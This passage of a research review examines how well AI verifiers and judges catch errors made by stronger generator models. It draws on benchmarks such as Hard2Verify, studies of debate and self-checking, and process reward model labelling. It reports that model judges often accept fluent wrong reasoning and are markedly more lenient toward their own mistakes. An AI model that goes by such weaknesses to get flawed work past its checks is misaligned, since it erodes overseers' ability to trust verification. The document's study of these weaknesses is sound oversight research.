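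Two later experiments are relevant to the explanation and don't rely on that count. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) deletes a necessary step from worked solutions or inserts a plausible but invented fact, then asks a judge whether the answer follows. Judges of every size passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a missing step. The largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a missing step and 2.0% of the intact ones.

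That judge therefore detects insertions more easily than omissions, and GPT-4o's mistake with the primes was an omission. The comparison is less reliable for the smaller judges, since one of them answered "valid" to 148 of 150 items. A missing step is also less serious than a missing case, because a judge that can fill in the step may find no error in the answer.

The other experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), examines how judges reason when they accept wrong answers in debates between models. In a common failure it calls frame inheritance, the judge adopts the answering model's reading of the problem and checks the answer against that reading instead of the problem itself. In 35% to 70% of wrong acceptances on coding problems, the judge had run only the test cases that appeared in the debate. Qwen2.5-72B made a similar mistake with the primes when it adopted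 GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd.

In the debates, TNR still varied widely among 2026 models. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the published shares imply that the judge rejected 35 of 45 wrong answers when the debate paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 23 of 47 when it paired Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. TPR was at least 97% in both.

### Hard2Verify's three generators

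Hard2Verify offers a step-level check with human labels that don't depend on an answer key. Pandit and colleagues split the results by generator for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as verifiers. All three caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct, compared with 38 of the other 128. Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to catch.

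This result agrees with Zhou and colleagues for weaker generators but not for stronger ones. GPT-5 got more solutions fully correct than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet its errors were easier to catch. With only three generators, it is hard to tell whether this comes from how Gemini writes or from noise. TPR doesn't follow generator strength either. As a verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

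Two features of the benchmark could also make Claude's errors look easier to catch than they are:

- **The problems differ.** The benchmark includes all of a generator's errors, not just those on problems that every generator got wrong. Claude fails on nearly everything, so its errors include some on the easier problems. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models catch errors more often when the problem is easier.
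- **Claude's solutions are longer.** Since errors carry forward, a verifier that catches an early mistake in a long solution gets credit for many later steps as well.

### Convincing wrong answers

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of a small verifier checking a strong policy, because it includes larger generators than those Zhou and colleagues tested and uses smaller versions of closed models as verifiers. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated seven generators on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, two in mathematics and three in factual knowledge.

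Each judge rated each answer twice. The first time, it saw only the question and the final answer, and could reason briefly. The second time, it also saw the generator's written reasoning, and had to give a verdict immediately. Zhu and colleagues split the answers by the first verdict to test whether the reasoning helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones. For wrong answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the table gives the percentage that the judges rejected after reading the reasoning.

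| Generator | Answers right | Rejected, if first accepted | Rejected, if first rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 32.9 | 71.0 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 80.3 |
| Tulu-3.1-8B | 48.8 | 60.6 | 87.1 |
| Grok-4 | 78.7 | 51.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.3 | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5 | 1.4 | 28.7 |

In the Qwen3 row, the judges accepted more than four fifths of the wrong answers they had rejected before seeing any reasoning. Some of that reversal may come from the lack of space to reason the second time, but the procedure was the same for all seven generators, so it can't explain the differences between them.

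Llama 4 Maverick is a clear exception. It got 90% of the problems right, yet its errors were about as easy to catch as those of the 7B and 8B models, so a generator's accuracy alone doesn't determine how hard its errors are to catch.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 made so few errors on MATH500 that a few unusual problems, or problems with wrong reference answers, could produce their scores. MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge benchmark, is more informative because the four larger models got 20% to 49% of the answers wrong. Of the wrong answers they had first accepted, the judges rejected 17% to 36% from the larger models and 38% to 58% from the three small models. Of the wrong answers they had first rejected, they rejected 39% to 66% and 71% to 92%, respectively. The general pattern therefore doesn't depend on small numbers of errors, although Zhu and colleagues didn't restrict the comparison to problems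 that every generator got wrong.

They also followed two small models through training, which kept the generator's size fixed. One stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour the kind of response that people or other models prefer. On GSM8K, this stage raised Tulu-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%. Of its wrong answers that the judges had first accepted, the share they rejected after reading the reasoning fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. For OLMo2-7B, this share fell less, from 61.2% to 57.4%. On MATH500, it barely changed for either model.

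Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones. Alternatively, the improved model may now solve the easier problems, so that its remaining errors are on problems where mistakes are harder to spot.

The reasoning doesn't seem to help people much either. In a study with 19 undergraduates and 40 MATH500 problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Cohen's kappa between the students and the model judges was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most researchers would call that moderate, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as high.

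### Relative size

A verifier's accuracy might depend only on its strength relative to the generator, in which case a 7B verifier would do as well against a 7B generator as a 70B verifier does against a 70B generator. The grid by Zhou and colleagues can test this because it varies the two strengths separately.

- **Along a row**, the verifier stays the same and the generator gets stronger. TNR falls sharply and TPR rises slightly.
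- **Down a column**, the generator stays the same and the verifier gets stronger. Balanced accuracy generally improves, but the benefit depends on the generator. GPT-4o rejects more wrong solutions than Qwen2.5-7B does when the generator is weak, and the gap narrows as the generator gets stronger. On language reasoning, both reject fewer than half of the strongest generator's errors, and the 7B model rejects slightly more than GPT-4o.
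- **Along the diagonal**, each model checks its own solutions, so verifier and generator are always equally strong. If only the ratio mattered, TNR would stay constant. But for nearly all verifiers TNR is high against weak generators and low against strong ones, which implies that it falls along the diagonal too.

The two strengths are therefore better predictors separately than as a ratio. Zhou and colleagues don't fit and compare these two predictive models, so this is an interpretation of the pattern rather than a statistical result. In a formula such as TNR = a + b × (verifier strength) − c × (generator strength), TNR would depend only on the difference in strength if b and c were equal. The grid suggests that c is larger than b when the generator is strong. Even this formula is too simple, because a stronger verifier helps less as the generator improves.

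The ratio of parameter counts is an even worse guide to what a verifier catches. Qwen2.5-72B is larger than both generators, with nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and more than twice as many as Qwen3-32B, but it still misses 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors. Qwen3-32B is better at solving the harder mathematics problems, so the verifier is the weaker model in that pairing despite its size.

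On the diagonal, where a model checks its own answers, it may be especially likely to miss mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measures this with six models that answer medical questions about images and check the answers. Every model judged the same wrong answers from all six without knowing which model wrote them. A statistical model then separated the effects of the verifier's leniency, how easy the generator's errors are to accept, and whether the verifier and generator are the same model.

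The odds that a verifier accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. If it would otherwise accept a wrong answer half the time, it would accept one of its own 70% to 90% of the time. The effect persists after accounting for the strengths of the generator and the verifier, so neither those strengths nor their ratio can explain it.

This slightly favours a small verifier, since it is a different model from the generator. Zhou and colleagues also cite a study by Lu and others in which checking worked particularly well when the verifier and the generator came from different model families. A small verifier distilled from the generator, or trained on its solutions, might lose some of this advantage.

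A search found no full grid of generator-verifier pairings among 2026 reasoning models on mathematics, with or without step labels. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests a few pairings of recent models, with a verifier questioning a prover's answer over several rounds. Answers that pass this process form a high-confidence group, which should be more accurate than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this group was 27.9 points more accurate than the rest when Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5, but 7.1 points less accurate when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The weak verifier tended to challenge answers on topics it half recognized and accept those it could not evaluate.

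Both models change between those two pairings, so we can't tell from them whether the verifier or the generator made the difference. A second comparison, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, keeps Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and changes only the verifier. Replacing Flash-Lite, a small model, with GPT-5.5-pro widened the accuracy gap between the high-confidence group and the rest from 6.6 to 17.3 points. The high-confidence group was 97.3% accurate with either verifier, but the answers left out of it were wrong 20.0% of the time with GPT-5.5-pro, compared with 9.3% with Flash-Lite. GPT-5.5-pro also used an average of 14.3 rounds of questioning per answer, while Flash-Lite used 1.9.

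## Whether verifiers fail on what they cannot solve

Verifiers miss errors most often when the generator solves more problems than the verifier does. An obvious explanation is that a model can't check solutions to problems it can't solve.

### What theory allows

In principle, a model can judge answers that it would almost never write. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a reward model (a model that scores answers) built from an ordinary language model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the model is to write it after training than before, so a correct answer can score well even if the model is still very unlikely to write it. Suppose that a model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer. If training triples the chance of each correct answer and makes each wrong answer slightly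 less likely, the scores separate right from wrong perfectly, but the model still writes a correct answer only three times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues also trained a small language model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Given a true cycle and a false one, the model scored the true one higher in 99.3% of test cases, but it never wrote a correct cycle itself. The proof shows that such models can exist, not that training usually produces them. Both results concern whole answers rather than individual steps.

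Being able to check steps can be almost the same as being able to solve the problem. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) considers a verifier that accepts a step only if it belongs to the one reference solution. Anyone with this verifier can find the solution by trying every possible step at each point and keeping the one that passes. For a 20-step solution with 10 possible steps at each point, this takes at most 200 checks, although there are 10^20 possible sequences.

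The count stays low only if the verifier also rejects valid steps that lead nowhere. If it accepted two of ten steps at every point, there would be about a million paths (2^20) over 20 steps. The set of possible steps must also be small. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a logical formula that is true for only one assignment of true and false to its variables. Checking a proposed assignment is fast, but no fast method finds the right one in general unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. If a single step can set all the variables, 100 variables allow about 10^30 possible steps. Written mathematics also allows a very large number of possible steps, because each step is a sentence or more of free text.

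*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of steps with a weak generator that has some chance of writing a correct next step. If that chance is 10%, the generator alone would write 20 correct steps in a row about once in 10^20 attempts. If a perfect verifier filters its proposals, it needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in total. "Correct" must again include progress towards the solution, so a verifier that recognizes progress supplies much of the ability to solve the problem. Many step verifiers judge only whether a step is valid, and these results don't imply that such verifiers must be able to solve the problem.

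### What the claim means

Testing whether verifiers fail on problems they can't solve requires defining "can't solve". A verifier's solving ability on a problem is the share of its own attempts that succeed, and the problem is solvable for that verifier if this share is above some cutoff, such as one half. The claim is then that a verifier more often accepts incorrect steps or rejects correct ones when the steps come from problems it can't solve than when they come from problems it can.

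Even if a verifier fails on problems it cannot solve, it may still be able to check a step it could not have produced. For example, a small model may be unlikely to find the factors of 8,051, but it can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A problem may also be out of the model's reach because of a single hard idea, while the other 19 steps of the solution are routine algebra that it can check easily.

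It also differs from the claim that most failures happen on problems the verifier can't solve. In this invented example, a verifier judges 200 incorrect steps.

| Problems | Incorrect steps | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable for the verifier | 120 | 30 | 25% |
| Not solvable for the verifier | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| All | 200 | 70 | 35% |

The verifier misses errors twice as often on problems it can't solve, and 57% of its misses (40 of 70) are on those problems. But that share depends on the mix of problems. If 160 of the steps came from problems it can solve and 40 from problems it can't, the same miss rates would give 40 misses on the first group and 20 on the second. Only a third of the misses would then be on problems it can't solve, with no change in the verifier.

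Neither figure measures how many failures a better solver would avoid. At the 25% rate, the verifier in the table would still have missed 20 of the 80 steps from problems it could not solve. Even if being unable to solve those problems caused the whole difference, making the verifier able to solve them would prevent only 20 of the 70 misses.

### Solving and checking in 15 models

Zhou and colleagues measured solving and verifying on the same problems. They defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate across all 15 models, and compared each model's balanced accuracy as a verifier with its solving ability at each difficulty level.

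Across all problems, better solvers are better verifiers, and the relationship is nearly a straight line. At medium difficulty, where the average success rate is 40% to 50%, the correlation is above 0.9. On hard mathematics, where success rates are 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy rises with solving ability at first and then levels off near 0.65. On hard knowledge and language-reasoning problems, balanced accuracy barely changes with solving ability.

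This supports a weaker claim than the one defined above. Models that solve more problems of a given difficulty tend to be better at checking solutions to problems of that difficulty, but this doesn't show that a given model fails to check solutions to the particular problems it can't solve. Strong solvers also tend to be newer or larger models, which may be better at checking for other reasons.

A simple baseline for judging the size of the effect is a verifier that solves the problem itself and accepts a solution only if the final answers match. If it solves a problem with probability s, its TPR is s. It rejects a wrong answer unless it reaches the same wrong answer itself. If two wrong answers never coincide, its TNR is therefore 1 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + s) ÷ 2. The table applies this baseline to approximate figures that Zhou and colleagues give for mathematics.

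| Average success rate on the problems | Verifier | Solving ability | Balanced accuracy | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 20% to 30% | Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 40% to 50% | A weaker model | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 40% to 50% | Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

On the medium problems, a 30-point gain in solving ability comes with a 5-point gain in balanced accuracy, a third of what the yardstick predicts. On the harder problems, a 20-point gain comes with no improvement. Qwen3-32B would apparently have judged the medium problems better by ignoring the solution's reasoning and comparing its own answer with the solution's. The yardstick is too generous because wrong answers sometimes match, but even if they matched three times in ten, it would still predict a balanced accuracy of 0.87 for Qwen3-32B on the medium problems. Something other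 than solving ability seems to limit this verifier's accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues explain the levelling off differently. Even the best models solve no more than about 60% of the hard problems, so perhaps none is strong enough to check solutions reliably. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because a problem with a wrong reference answer looks hard and limits the measured accuracy of every verifier.

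Results on the easiest problems show that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to verify solutions to it reliably. Where average success is above 90%, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy when verifying differs by about 0.1. Almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's verification errors there must be on problems it can solve. In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B solved the problem about sums of primes while checking another model's work, but still accepted a faulty solution.

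### Rejecting correct work on hard problems

Balanced accuracy averages the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), and difficulty affects them differently. In all three subjects, TPR falls steadily as problems get harder, so verifiers reject more correct solutions. TNR shows no clear trend for the models without long reasoning, so those models don't consistently accept more wrong solutions as problems get harder.

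The yardstick verifier behaves the same way. When it can't solve a problem, it rejects every correct solution, because the solution's answer doesn't match the verifier's. It also correctly rejects most wrong solutions, but only because its own wrong answer usually differs from theirs.

On hard multiple-choice problems in language reasoning, verifiers scored below the 50% that random guessing would give. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that solve the problem and compare answers. If a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, as in the knowledge questions, it would reject eight in nine wrong answers and have a balanced accuracy of 44%.

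To test whether real verifiers work this way, Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level and examined GPT-4o's checks of them. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label whether GPT-4o had worked out its own full or partial answer in each check, and whether its reasoning contained a mistake. On the hard set, GPT-4o's own reference answer contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrong rejections. The share was lower on easier problems.

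Zhou and colleagues call such mistakes a large driving factor, but about 61% of the wrong rejections on the hard set had no detected mistake of this kind. The remaining 39.1% is hard to interpret, because a check that rejects a correct solution nearly always contains a false statement somewhere, and the prompt for GPT-4.1-mini counts any false mathematical or logical statement as a mistake. The figure may therefore mostly reflect how often GPT-4o tried to solve the problem. It would be easier to interpret if compared with the rate of mistakes in checks that accepted a correct solution.

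Labeling solutions by their final answers also penalizes a verifier for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step. ProcessBench showed that such solutions are more common on hard problems. If a fifth of the right-answer solutions to a set of problems were flawed, a perfect step verifier would have a measured TPR of 80%. Part of the fall in TPR may therefore come from verifiers correctly noticing flawed steps.

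Unlike the other models, the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with long reasoning switched on, have lower TPR and TNR on harder problems in all three subjects. This is the study's best evidence that verifiers miss more errors on problems they cannot solve. However, it comes from two models, and the study groups problems by how hard they are for all 15 models rather than for the verifier itself.

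### Models that judge their own proofs

Pandit and colleagues compared solving with verifying on Hard2Verify, and the result seems to contradict the claim. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged the solutions they had written. For every solution, Pandit and colleagues calculated two rates:

- The *solve rate* is the share of steps that human annotators marked correct.
- The *verification rate* is the share of steps on which the model's verdict agreed with the annotators.

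All three models had a higher verification rate on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues find this encouraging because verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the strongest generators.

The comparison is a weak test. A verifier that accepts everything agrees with the annotators on exactly the correct steps, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. If six of ten steps are correct, both rates are 60%. If the verifier then rejects one of the four incorrect steps, its verification rate rises to 70%, although it still misses three errors. In general, the verification rate exceeds the solve rate whenever a verifier rejects more incorrect steps than correct ones. In Hard2Verify, 58% of all steps are correct. Llama-3.3-70B accepts about nine in ten incorrect steps, yet it would agree with the annotators on about 61% of all steps.

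A solve rate measured in steps also overstates how much a model can solve. Claude got more than half of its steps right, but hardly any of its solutions were entirely correct. All three models tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps. Their verification rates therefore include many early steps that are probably easy both to write and to check.

Self-checking also differs from checking by a smaller model, because the verifier is as strong as the generator and, as *Verification Mirage* found, a model can be unusually lenient with its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed its own errors most often, but GPT-5 missed Gemini's errors most often too, so those errors may be harder to detect.

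Pandit and colleagues noted that models better at mathematics ranked higher as verifiers on Hard2Verify, which bears on the claim that verifiers fail on what they cannot solve. But the two rankings match only approximately, and as with the correlation among the 15 models, the comparison is between models rather than problems.

### Twelve prompts that find errors

Naik and colleagues argue that small models can find most errors in Olympiad-level proofs, but that ordinary prompts don't bring out this ability. They noticed two common failures in verifiers that accept flawed proofs. In one, the verifier repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. In the other, it fills a gap with its own argument and approves the proof as if the argument had been there. The second failure may even come from mathematical skill, since a weaker model might not find an argument to fill the gap.

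To test whether the models could see these errors at all, they searched for better prompts:

1. They took 200 graded proofs, of which 140 were flawed and 60 correct.
2. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each flawed proof, with access to a correct proof and the grading rubric.
3. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, repeatedly rewrote a set of prompts for gpt-oss-120B. The aim was that at least one prompt in the set would lead it to the right error in every flawed proof.
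4. gpt-oss-120B itself judged whether each error it had found matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

The search produced 12 prompts. One instructs the verifier to identify the logical premises of each step, another to look for false lemmas, and another to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs. With all 12, gpt-oss-120B found 137 of the 140 errors. It found far fewer with any single prompt. With the strictest, which instructs the verifier to assume that the proof is wrong, it found 108.

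With the same prompts, gpt-oss-20B found 137 errors and Qwen3.5-35B found 90. Only 85.4% and 84.6% of these, respectively, matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions, which leaves about 117 and 76 confirmed. Even so, the smallest of the three models found the labelled error in more than four fifths of the flawed proofs. That would be strong evidence against the claim if these models can't solve most of the problems, but Naik and colleagues did not measure how many they could solve, and there are other reasons for caution.

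The most serious problem is false alarms. The search rewarded only finding errors, and some of the prompts reject many correct proofs. On a larger set of 1,000 proofs, the worst prompt rejected 37.3% of the correct ones. A verifier that rejected a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts objected would reject at least that many correct proofs, and probably many more. If each prompt wrongly rejected 10% of correct proofs independently of the others, 72% of correct proofs would fail at least one. Even if the combined verifier rejected only 37.3% of correct proofs and missed no errors, its balanced accuracy would be at most 81%, below the 87.7% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged with ordinary prompts.

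Finding the right error is still harder than rejecting the proof. A verifier that reported errors everywhere would reject all 140 flawed proofs, but most of the errors it reported wouldn't match the descriptions, so the false alarms don't invalidate the result. But because of them, the prompts show only which errors a model can find when it tries 12 approaches, not how reliably it can judge a proof.

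The descriptions may also be wrong, because a model wrote them. Naik and colleagues inspected 15 of the 140. Even if all 15 were right, a sample that small is compatible with an error rate as high as 18%. The matching has the same weakness, since gpt-oss-120B judged its own answers.

Finally, the search tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs it used to count errors. The instructions asked for general prompts, but some of those it produced look specific. The prompt about false lemmas, for example, tells the verifier to watch for claims about splitting a tree (a type of network) by removing an edge, and suggests a star-shaped tree as a counterexample. A verifier with that hint has less to find on its own. The success of gpt-oss-20B shows that the hints work for another model, but not that they work on new proofs.

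A later stage of the study combines a revised set of prompts by voting. It tests new proofs and keeps false alarms under control, but it doesn't measure solving ability either. The search is mainly evidence that a missed error isn't always beyond the verifier's understanding, since the model could recognize the error at least some of the time once a prompt told it what kind of thing to look for.

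### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Verifiers reject more correct work as problems with a final answer get harder, but weak verifiers accept flawed work on open-ended proofs. These findings seem to conflict because the same weakness appears to cause opposite mistakes.

One explanation is that a verifier can compare a solution with its own answer only when the problem has a final answer. If its own answer is wrong, it has a reason to reject a correct solution. A proof problem already states what is to be proved, so the verifier has to look for a specific flaw, and it accepts the proof if it finds none. Verifiers that cannot solve a problem would then tend to reject correct final answers and accept flawed proofs.

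Verifiers that only compared answers on final-answer problems would rarely accept wrong ones, but verifiers often do when the generator is strong. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of the wrong solutions from Qwen3-32B. If it had only compared answers, it would have had to reach the same wrong answer as the generator 83% of the time, which is hard to believe even allowing for mistakes in the answer key. Zhu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that verifiers can give up their own answers, because judges that had rejected a wrong answer often accepted it after reading the reasoning.

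If the explanation is right, verifiers of proofs should also rarely reject correct work. That holds for most of the prompted language models on Hard2Verify, and small models in the 2026 proof study accept correct proofs about as often as the leading closed models do. But strict prompts made gpt-oss-120B reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and requiring GPT-5.2 to grade step by step had a similar effect. The amount of evidence a prompt requires seems to influence the type of mistake at least as much as the type of problem does.

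Differences in labeling may also explain some of the conflict. With final-answer labels, a verifier is marked wrong for objecting to a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Under Hard2Verify's rule, a verifier is marked wrong for accepting a true but poorly justified step. The same verifier could therefore look too strict by the first standard and too lenient by the second.

Comparing answers therefore probably explains some of the wrong rejections on hard problems, but not the wrong acceptances. Hard2Verify could test this more directly, because 157 of its 200 solutions are open-ended and the other 43 are not. The same three generators wrote both groups, and the annotators used the same rule for both. If verifiers rejected correct steps more often in the 43 solutions that aren't open-ended, the type of problem would be the likely cause. With so few of these solutions, only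 a large difference would be convincing.

### An experiment that would settle the claim

None of the three studies combines all the measurements that the claim needs.

| Study | Labels | Solving ability on the same problems |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Final answer of each solution | 64 attempts per model |
| Pandit and colleagues | Every step, by human experts | One attempt each by three models |
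| Naik and colleagues | Whole proofs by human experts, errors by a model | Not measured |

A suitable experiment would start with solutions that have human step labels. Each verifier would attempt every problem many times without seeing these solutions, and would then judge every step in them. It would make sense to begin with problems that have a final answer, because a program could grade the attempts, while proofs would need human graders, which is expensive.

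The analysis would have to separate the verifier's solving ability from everything else that makes an error hard to see. Comparing solvable with unsolvable problems isn't enough, because errors on hard problems may be subtler for every verifier. A better comparison uses the same incorrect step and several verifiers, some of which can solve the problem and some of which can't. In a statistical model, the log-odds that a verifier rejects an incorrect step could be:

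verifier's general strictness + how visible the error is + b × verifier's solving ability on that problem

If b is near zero, a verifier's ability to solve the particular problem doesn't matter, and missed errors depend on the verifier or the error instead. If b is large, verifiers do tend to miss errors in problems they cannot solve. A separate fit for correct steps would show whether they also tend to wrongly reject steps in those problems.

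The sample would have to be fairly large. With the invented miss rates of 25% and 50% on 120 and 80 incorrect steps, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the 25-point gap would be clear. A 10-point gap would need about four times as many steps, far more than the 158 first errors in Hard2Verify.

The cause of this difference could be tested by having the verifiers judge the same steps again with a correct reference solution, as human annotators do. If they then missed errors no more often on problems they cannot solve than on those they can, the difference was probably due to their lack of a solution. If they missed as many as before, better prompts or more careful reading would be a more promising remedy.

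Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krumdick and others, who found that how well a model evaluates answers depends significantly on whether it can answer the question itself. They also cite Tan and others, who found that the ability to pick the better of two answers correlated with the ability to solve the same problems. Both studies concern judgements of answers, so they don't settle the question for steps.

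Hard2Verify provides data for a rough test of whether verifiers fail on problems they cannot solve. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted all 80 problems and judged each other's steps and Claude's, and human experts labelled the attempts that remained after filtering. For each of the two models, one could easily compare how often it rejected other models' incorrect steps on problems it got fully right and on problems it didn't. One attempt per problem is a crude measure of solving ability, and the two groups of problems would still differ in difficulty. Claude got only four solutions fully right, too few to include it in the comparison.

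## Verifiers trained on the steps of weaker models

A verifier can also fail because of its training data, even on problems that it could solve itself. A PRM learns to score steps from labelled solutions, often written by an older or weaker model than the policy it later checks. The newer policy may write longer steps, format them differently and make errors that the training solutions rarely contain. The labels can also mislead, because many PRM datasets label a step by whether some other model reached the right answer from there, not by whether the step is correct.

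### Labelling steps by finishing the solution

To avoid paying people to label steps, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. They took a solution to a problem with a known answer, cut it off after a given step, and had a model, which I will call the *completer*, write several endings. They then compared the final answer of each ending with the known one.

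A step can be labelled from its endings in two ways. A share label is the fraction of endings that reach the right answer, and an any-success label is 1 if at least one ending does and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on any-success labels, which were simpler to use, and found that share labels gave a verifier of about the same quality. Their completer, the mathematics model Llemma-7B, wrote eight endings per step for about 440,000 solutions.

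Suppose a problem asks for the largest prime factor of 10,004. The answer is 61. One solution starts by writing 10,004 as 10⁴ + 4. This is a good idea because x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), which gives 122 × 82. Another solution starts by writing 10,004 as 4 × 2,501 and wrongly claims that 2,501, which is 41 × 61, is prime. For three completers, the table gives invented counts of how many of eight endings might reach 61 from each step.

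| Step | Weak completer | Medium completer | Very strong completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,004 = 10⁴ + 4 (correct) | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 10,004 = 4 × 2,501, and 2,501 is prime (incorrect) | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The weak completer doesn't know the identity, so the good but difficult step gets the same label as the false claim. The very strong completer rechecks the claim and recovers every time, so both steps get perfect labels. Only the medium completer separates them, with share labels of 0.63 for the good step and 0.13 for the false claim. Under the any-success rule, even the medium completer gives both steps the same label, because one lucky recovery is enough to label the false claim good.

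Eight endings also give a noisy estimate. If a completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, there is a 57% chance that at least one of its eight endings succeeds. If it has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer from a correct step, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against 160 steps they labelled by hand. With a 70B completer and four endings per step, 86% of the any-success labels were right. Accuracy fell with more endings, which they attribute to the completer eventually reaching the right answer from wrong steps. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer did much worse if its training data left out the test questions. The 160 steps came from GSM8K, whose grade-school problems a 70B model can usually finish. A 7B completer on competition problems would probably mislabel more steps.

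*DuaShepherd* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much this matters by training the same 7B model twice, once on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues and once on the Math-Shepherd labels. The table gives balanced F1 for identifying the first error on ProcessBench, from the easiest collection to the hardest.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
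| Human judgements | 61.2 | 66.1 | 51.6 | 51.0 |
| Completions | 60.3 | 27.8 | 8.9 | 4.1 |

The two verifiers are equally good on grade-school problems, but the one trained on completions is nearly useless on the hardest. A plausible reason is that it learned to predict whether a weak model would succeed. A weak model usually fails on a hard problem, so the verifier would give even correct steps low scores. Wu and colleagues counted any step that scored below 0.5 as an error, so such a verifier would reject good solutions and place the error too early in flawed ones. The comparison is confounded, though, because the human annotators labelled solutions by GPT-4, while the Math-Shepherd solutions came from 7B and 13B models.

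### Completers that are too strong or too weak

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, examine which completers give useful labels. They argue that a step's score should be the change it makes to the completer's success rate:

progress = success rate after the step − success rate before the step

A plain success rate depends on the quality of both the step and everything before it. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can outscore one that raises it by 0.20 if it starts from a better position.

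The change is close to zero for nearly every step if the completer is very strong, because it succeeds with or without the step, or very weak, because it fails either way. The labels then don't separate good steps from bad ones. Setlur and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy task in which a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols. They could set the completer's strength to any value. The policy started at strength 5, and only completers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped it learn faster than it did with rewards for the final result alone.

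They then prove a lower bound on how much one small training update improves a policy when its reward includes the completer's progress scores. The bound depends on two properties of the completer:

- Its scores should differ widely across the steps that the policy might take from the same point. In symbols, the variance of A over the policy's steps should be large, where A is the progress score.
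- Its scores should not contradict the policy's own. A step that improves the policy's chance of success should not usually reduce the completer's.

The proof assumes exact scores and a simplified policy, but neither assumption requires the completer to be stronger than the policy. A weaker model can qualify if it succeeds from some of the policy's steps and fails from others.

One way to adjust a completer's strength is to give it K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the success rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 0.1 after a bad step and 0.3 after a good one, the gap between their success rates is 0.20 with one attempt, 0.42 with four and 0.03 with 32. In beam search experiments with Gemma 2B, four attempts worked better than two or 32. Beam search extends several partial solutions at a time and keeps the ones that the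 verifier scores highest.

Setlur and colleagues also used the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma models as completers for one another. The 9B model was the best completer for the 2B and 27B policies, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B policy. The result for the 27B policy suggests that a weaker model can provide useful labels for a stronger policy. However, the only other large completer for that policy was the policy itself, and Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy's own progress scores add little. The 9B model may therefore have done best because it was different from the policy rather than because it was weaker.

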